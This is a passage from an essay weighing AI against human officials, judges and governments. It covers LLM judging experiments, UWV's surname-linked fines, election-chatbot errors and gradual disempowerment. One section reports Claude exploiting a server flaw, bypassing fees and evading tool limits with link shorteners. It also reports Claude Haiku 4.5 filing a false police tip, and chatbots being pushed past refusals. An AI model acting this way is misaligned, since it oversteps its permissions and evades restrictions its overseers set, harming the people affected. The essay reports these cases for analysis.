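The study is strong evidence that judges were bad at ranking defendants by risk, but weaker evidence for replacing them. It was a simulation, and a judge might reasonably consider a defendant's job or children as well as the risk. The study also took the purpose of bail as given. New York's decision to end cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies in 2020 was political, and predictions of missed court dates could not have settled it.

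### Language models in the judge's seat

Unlike bail models, which produce a number, language models can read the arguments in a case and write a ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an invented appeal by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. Some judges read a precedent that supported the conviction, and others read one that undermined it. The officer was either remorseful or defiant, which should have made no legal difference.

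When the precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it every time for the defiant officer but 40% of the time for the remorseful one. OpenAI's GPT-4o upheld it in 96% and 100% of its runs, respectively. Law students in the same experiment behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges. However, each version of the case had only about eight judges, and GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the longest documents because the full texts did not fit. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so a judge who departed from one had not necessarily broken the law.

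The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), used a more ordinary case. A woman badly injured in a car crash sues the friend who was driving. A court has put her damages for pain, disfigurement and similar harm at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law has no limit, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. If the court is in Wyoming, the judge must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the crash happened. If it is in South Dakota, the judge follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers of the original experiment took to mean the state where both people lived.

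The 61 federal judges in the original experiment followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Neither the judges nor the models favoured the more sympathetic party. Older models followed the law between 50% and 92% of the time.

The judges' score is less embarrassing than it looks. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, and the South Dakota standard arguably lets a judge choose either state's law. Posner and Saran think so too, so some of the "errors" may be legitimate disagreement. The judges also seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the law required it in 46%, and they departed from the law further under the loose standard than under the fixed rule.

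Whether that makes them worse judges depends on what judges are supposed to do. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit as unconstitutional, and courts in other states have struck down similar laws. A court staffed by GPT-5 would presumably have applied the limit until someone removed it. But most of the judges' written opinions did not mention the limit. A defendant who had to pay an extra $500,000 because a judge found the law unfair would have had no chance to contest that reason.

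*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* tested noise more directly, with two fictional cases of rape and violence. Sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied significantly less than those of 123 retired judges, and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Closeness to the average is weak evidence of better sentencing, because a machine that always imposed the average sentence would score perfectly without considering the facts of the case, and the average may itself be too harsh or too lenient.

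Models can also be noisy. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same model often reached different results from the same facts and law. Some models did this on up to half of the questions.

### Fines for people with foreign surnames

Officials' errors sometimes follow a pattern. In October 2026 the newspaper AD and the television programme EenVandaag published an investigation of UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. An internal UWV analysis had divided 1,682 fraud-unit files by whether the person's surname was Dutch. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives the figures for two regions.

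| | Alkmaar, Amsterdam and Utrecht | Southern district |
|---|---|---|
| People in the files with non-Dutch surnames | 44% | 36% |
| Their share of the fines | 74% | 71% |

People with non-Dutch surnames therefore received about 3.6 times as many fines per person as other people in the first region, and about 4.4 times as many in the second. In the southern district they also paid 98% of the total amount, which would make their average fine about 20 times as large as other people's. That gap is so large that a few very large fines may explain much of it, especially as the analysts examined fewer files there.

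The figures don't prove discrimination. People in one group may have committed more serious violations, or repeated ones, and it is not publicly known which files the analysts compared. UWV told the ANP news agency that the data and method were unsuitable for drawing conclusions, according to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026). But the analysts had recommended further research, and EenVandaag's *Racisme en discriminatie bij afdeling handhaving UWV* (2026) reports that UWV never carried it out, although its board had the results from December 2025.

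Other evidence makes the innocent explanation less convincing. About ten current and former employees described racism in the unit. Minke van den Berg, who interviewed departing staff, said they had told her that colleagues gave people with foreign names extra scrutiny. Her manager did little when she raised it. A 2015 instruction for detecting sham employment contracts listed "country of origin" among possible risk factors. UWV says that staff never used this factor and that the agency removed it in 2020, but until at least mid-2026 the words were crossed out with a thin line and still legible.

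None of the published reports says that an algorithm chose the files, but it can't be ruled out, because UWV uses software to pick out some cases. It had three scans in October 2023, including one that looked for people to blame for losing their jobs, according to Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Structuur van de uitvoering werk en inkomen (SUWI)* (2023). Maarten Camps, then the agency's chairman, later wrote that only one risk scan was still in use for enforcement. A magazine that UWV published with its 2023 annual report says that a signal from a scan only prompts staff to investigate, and that UWV never imposes a fine automatically. Software may therefore have brought some of these people to the unit's attention, but officials decided whom to fine. A scan that flagged too many foreigners also would not by itself explain why those foreigners were then fined more often,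 because the analysis compared people who already had a file.

The same magazine reports that when one of the scans turned out to be flawed, UWV stopped the investigations the scan had triggered and decided to repay the fines, even though most of the people investigated had broken the rules. It could do this because the cases all came from the same scan. There is no list of people whom an official fined because of their name. An outside study was due by the end of 2026, but EenVandaag's sources say it mostly looks at differences between offices.

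### Why the same error rate can do different harm

GPT-4.1, one of the older models in the car-crash experiment, followed the law 50% of the time, almost the same as the judges' 52%. But it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Somebody suing in Wyoming would have had a reasonable chance of a correct ruling from a human judge, and another chance if a second judge heard the case. GPT-4.1 would have ruled wrongly however many times it was asked.

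The difference matters even more when the same people face repeated decisions. Suppose 1,000 households all qualify for a benefit, and each gets a new decision every month for ten months. Officials wrongly refuse 10% of the time, at random. A model has the same error rate, but it refuses the same 100 households every month, perhaps because their earnings are irregular. A household that misses three payments in a row loses its home.

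| | Officials | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Households refused at least once | about 651 | 100 |
| Households that lose their home | about 7 | 100 |

An auditor who compared only the error rates would rate the officials and the AI equally. The officials inconvenience far more people, but most households can survive one bad month. If each refusal did the same small amount of harm, however many times a household was refused, the total harm would be equal, and the question would be whether it is fairer to spread that harm across 651 households or concentrate it on 100.

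As with Robodebt, the model's errors would be easier to repair than the officials' once somebody admitted them. One correction could restore payments to all 100 households, while someone would have to check the officials' refusals one by one.

Claimants can argue with an official, and a government can dismiss one. Posner and Saran doubt that politicians or voters would accept judges they could not influence through appointments. In practice this protection is uneven, since US federal judges serve for life and complaints inside UWV seem to have changed little. A government could replace a bad model in a day but may need years to change the habits of a 600-person fraud unit. Still, an official who refuses to carry out a cruel instruction protects the people on their own list even if every colleague obeys, and nobody could do this if a single model handled every case.

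### Where each does better

The evidence favours the machine where officials make the same prediction thousands of times, the file contains most of the relevant information, and the result is soon known. Bail decisions nearly meet these conditions, although someone still has to decide how much risk justifies jail. A machine also has an advantage in applying a clear rule to agreed facts, as GPT-5 did in the Wyoming cases, provided that the rule is fair and someone keeps checking the results against independent evidence.

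People do better when they know something the file leaves out, as child-protection staff in Allegheny County did when they had heard the caller. They are also the safer choice when applying a rule as written would cause an injustice its drafters did not foresee, or when the same households would bear every mistake and have nowhere else to apply. An agency should still measure how its officials decide, because the alternative to a flawed model may be a fraud unit like UWV's.

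Asylum claims are hard for both human judges and AI models. The gap between 5% and 88% reflects very badly on human judgement, but a model would have little outcome data to learn from, because governments rarely find out what happened to the people they sent home. A model trained on past rulings might grant asylum at a rate somewhere between those of the two judges. It would then treat similar applicants alike, which is an improvement, but nobody would know whether it was treating them correctly. Having two judges decide each claim independently, with a third hearing the cases on which they disagree, would also reduce the role of chance, and the disagreements would show where the law is unclear.

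## Which of these costs would a far more capable AI avoid?

Most of the failures described so far involved crude software, such as Robodebt's averaging formula. Someone who hopes for government by superintelligence could reasonably object that these cases show only what bad software does.

A far more capable AI would be unlikely to make Robodebt's mistake of averaging yearly income across fortnights. Any current chatbot can explain why a yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But officials kept Robodebt going for years after lawyers had warned that it might be unlawful, and a more capable AI would not necessarily have stopped them.

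### The magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) sets aside the problem of weak software with a thought experiment. A society discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, it does much better than human experts at reaching the goals, and nobody has yet found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

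The argument for using AI to govern has three premises. A society should judge policies by its fundamental values, it should adopt the policies that best serve those values, and AI is better than people at finding and carrying out these policies in certain complex areas. Sætra assumes the third premise for the sake of argument, but did not think the AI of 2020 met it. Sætra then considers five objections: that people need politics to be satisfied, that they will not accept a government they take no part in, that machines should not make decisions affecting human wellbeing, that nobody can understand how the AI works, and that nobody would be accountable for it.

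The objection about wellbeing is the weakest, because taken literally it would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assist. On the objection about understanding, Sætra points out that politicians often can't follow their experts' reasoning either, but can judge the experts by their results. A human council could set the machine's goals and be accountable for what the machine does. If everybody could join the debate about those goals, people might even participate more in politics than they do now. These are fair replies to anyone who compares AI with an ideal democracy, since few citizens today have any say in how a tax office writes its rules.

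But the replies depend on conditions that are hard to meet. People can judge the box by its results only if they agree on which results matter and can observe them. Setting the goals gives people control only if the goals determine the policies. Sætra also leaves bias, privacy and freedom out of the argument, and accepts that people may fear a machine that will "err in ways we will not be able to uncover, or correct". The conclusion therefore holds only if people keep control of society's values, monitor the system and have a backup in case it fails. According to the University of Oslo's summary of Sætra's view, people who think human involvement in politics is important may need new and stronger arguments for it.

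The box's clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a machine has made *n* independent decisions without a major error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no errors. After 300 policies without a major error, the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a government that made one major decision a year would have a 26% chance of at least one major error in 30 years. The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the tests. Sætra notes that Covid-19 caused problems for many machine-learning models that had learned from normal behaviour.

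### Mistakes that should become rarer

Errors of fact and calculation should become less common as AI improves. Tests of chatbots on election questions are consistent with this, but they don't measure a trend because they used different questions and different chatbots. Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* reports that half of the answers from leading models in a 2024 test were inaccurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. The figure was 13.9% in an October 2026 test of questions about how to vote.

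McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR on the October results of a test of seven chatbots by researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. They found that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports large differences between products. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the testing through its developer interface. The researchers said they had compared this with the web version and found similar results.

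Many of these mistakes probably come from old information rather than poor reasoning. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* notes that deadlines, ballot procedures and polling places differ across thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A system that checked the official website first would avoid this, and a government's own AI could have direct access to the records. But Anthropic makes some of the most capable models in the world, so capability did not guarantee correct answers. The published accounts also give no human baseline, such as how often election offices get the same questions wrong on the telephone.

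NPR's own test found a problem that better information would not fix. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, in which the user might claim to be in a hurry, four of them listed candidates for voters who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to get this response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That may be so, but people will also push an AI authority to bend its rules, and they will have much more to gain.

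### A false tip to the police

Capable models can also take actions that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds, some on American government websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a token or fee protecting some data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

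The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In an automated test on 18 July 2026, its task was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic in October and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

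A more capable model would probably have recognised that inventing evidence about a murder was wrong even though no rule forbade it. It's less clear that greater capability would fix the other behaviour. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that most of the cases were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A more skilled model can find more ways around a restriction, so it also has to be better at recognising when to stop. Anthropic is changing its training to reduce this behaviour, and has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

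The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, so it never reached a detective and did no known harm. A separate system, which Anthropic did not run, had contained the mistake before Anthropic knew about it. This kind of luck would be less likely if one AI authority ran both the agents and the filters.

### How far governing resembles driving

Self-driving cars help show which costs a better machine would remove. Nearly everyone counts a crash as a failure, and cars drive so many miles that crash counts soon become informative. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be fairly confident that it was safer, which a large fleet can do. But a country might reform its pension system once in a decade, and no two reforms are alike, so there would be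 much less evidence for judging whether an AI did it better.

Some government work does resemble driving. An agency either pays a widow the amount the law sets or it doesn't, it makes many such payments every month, and an independent auditor can check a random sample. If AI made fewer mistakes than officials in such a sample, and its mistakes were no more harmful, there would be a good case for letting it calculate the payments. The comparison with driving fails when people disagree about what the work should achieve.

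Sætra suggests AI could plan a country's response to a pandemic, based on how much risk the society will tolerate. Suppose it correctly predicts that closing schools and shops for a month would save 1,000 lives and cost €3 billion, or €3 million per life. A country willing to spend at most €2 million to save a life should keep schools and shops open, and one willing to spend €5 million should close them. If most of the people saved are very old and most of the cost falls on children, some voters will reject this way of deciding altogether. Better predictions would still help, because nobody could then pretend the closure would save 10,000 lives, but they wouldn't determine how much a month of school is worth.

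*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study of health spending in Thailand, therefore recommends that AI show people the trade-offs between competing values instead of combining them into one score. This could work well for a few large decisions, but governments make thousands of smaller ones. In Sætra's division of labour, people choose the values and AI chooses the policies, which works only if broad values can settle those smaller decisions. Amsterdam wanted its welfare model to be fair but still had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. A capable AI might make such choices sensibly, perhaps as most voters would, but it would then be doing part of the job that Sætra reserves for people.

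### What people keep from an authority

More intelligence also can't fully make up for information that people withhold. Suppose 30% of tenants dislike a new housing policy, but half of them, afraid of losing their homes, say in a government survey that they approve. The survey will show 15% against. It would show the same result if only 15% disliked the policy and everyone answered honestly. No AI, however intelligent, could distinguish these two situations using the survey alone.

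The AI could look for other evidence of what tenants think, such as private messages, but reading those would give people more reason to hide their views. A less intrusive method is the randomised response survey. Each tenant secretly tosses a coin, says they dislike the policy if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% say they dislike it, the AI can subtract the 50% whose coins landed heads and double the remaining 15 points, which gives 30%. It learns how many tenants dislike the policy without learning which ones. But the method works only if tenants believe that nobody is watching the coin, and an authority that monitors almost everything else may struggle to convince them.

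### Could an AI authority correct itself?

A far more capable AI should fail less often, but one failure could still affect just as many people. If a single system pays every pension, a fault that occurs once in 30 years can still stop everyone's money in the same week. This is why Sætra insists on a backup. A second AI is a poor backup if it shares the first one's errors. Human skills fade without practice, so officials who have not decided a claim for ten years could not suddenly take over hundreds of thousands of them.

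Defenders of AI government can reply that a sufficiently capable AI would understand all this and plan for it. Sætra notes that AI could experiment continuously and update its policies. It might try a new benefit rule in 50 randomly chosen towns while 50 others kept the old one, pay critics to look for its mistakes, and leave some districts to human officials for comparison. AI has already overturned beliefs that mathematicians held for decades, so it can challenge accepted ideas. Human governments seldom test their policies this carefully, and an AI that did would probably correct many mistakes sooner.

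But a trial shows only what somebody chose to measure. If the AI records rent arrears but not whether tenants feel free to complain, it could judge a policy that frightens tenants a success. An authority that invites criticism can also decide that the critics are wrong. Robodebt had many critics, but the government stopped using income averaging only after challenges in the Federal Court. For an AI authority, the equivalent protection would be someone outside it who could stop a policy even if the AI still rated it the best.

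### Why states may stop listening to people they don't need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people would gradually lose this kind of power even if every AI did what its owners asked. Citizens influence a state through elections, but the state also has to keep them reasonably content because it needs their taxes, work and cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can refuse to carry out an order. If AI does these jobs, the state loses a practical reason to keep citizens content.

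For example, if a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by a quarter of the workforce could cost it 20% of its income. If AI does most of the work and taxes on wages provide only 10% of revenue, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can therefore depend less on their citizens.

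This result could come about without any government intending it. Every government has reasons to automate, because AI could make administration cheaper, give it an advantage over rival states, and supply officials who don't take bribes or challenge orders. Public services might improve and crime might fall while elections gradually came to matter less. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would lose their basic freedoms or struggle to meet their basic needs. One remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but this would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Bullock and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that private groups with powerful AI could leave the state too weak to govern.

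The argument is about a cost that no test of an AI's decisions would reveal, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and remains a democracy, though it was already a stable one when it found the oil. States have also treated people terribly while depending on their labour, as slave economies did. Many democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work. But pensioners vote and have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, so their position may not show how a state would treat a whole population it didn't need.

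Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They admit that limits on AI would mostly delay the process, because countries that gave up AI's benefits could fall behind those that didn't. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

### Could a peaceful loss of power be good?

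Some critics accept that people may lose power but argue that this need not be a disaster. Aristocrats lost much of their influence in the industrial revolution, yet many still lived comfortably and most other people eventually gained. Humans might likewise own property, trade with AI systems and live well under laws that protected them. If AI systems have experiences and interests of their own, their gains should count too.

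Suppose people and AI systems each start with half of the world's wealth, and people's half grows by 3% a year while the AI systems' half grows by 6%. After 50 years, people would own only 19% of the total, but they would have 4.4 times as much as they started with. Whether this made them better off would depend on prices. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy. If those became ten times as expensive, people could afford less of them than before.

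The example also assumes that people can keep what they own. Retired people can live on their investments because courts and police protect their property, and most of the people who run those institutions hope to retire too. AI officials might have no such interest in protecting human property. The comparison with aristocrats is reassuring mainly about those who kept their estates, since in the French and Russian revolutions many aristocrats lost their property, and some their lives, as well as their influence. The gains to AI could outweigh such losses only if AI systems can be better or worse off, which nobody has established.

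### What would change each side's mind?

Advocates of an AI authority would have to show that it makes fewer harmful mistakes than officials do. Their evidence would have to come from outside the authority and cover people who were refused and never complained. They would also have to show that its safeguards work in practice. For example, a government could switch the system off in one region for a week to find out whether its human backup can cope. Courts would have to be able to overturn decisions that the AI continued to defend, and the authority would have to obey their rulings.

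Critics who cite Robodebt would have to show which of its faults persist as AI improves. Researchers could give successive generations of models the same thousand benefit files, with known correct answers, and see whether mistakes become rarer, more alike or harder for reviewers to spot. If mistakes only became rarer, the case against automating such work would be much weaker, though the argument about who chooses the rules would remain.

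Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in the police, the courts and policymaking, and how effectively democratic institutions still influence results. If AI took over most of that work and elections still changed policy as much as before, their prediction would look doubtful. People who welcome a peaceful decline in human power would need evidence that legal protections last when the people they protect can no longer enforce them. A small, reversible trial could hardly provide that evidence, because participants could still take their power back.
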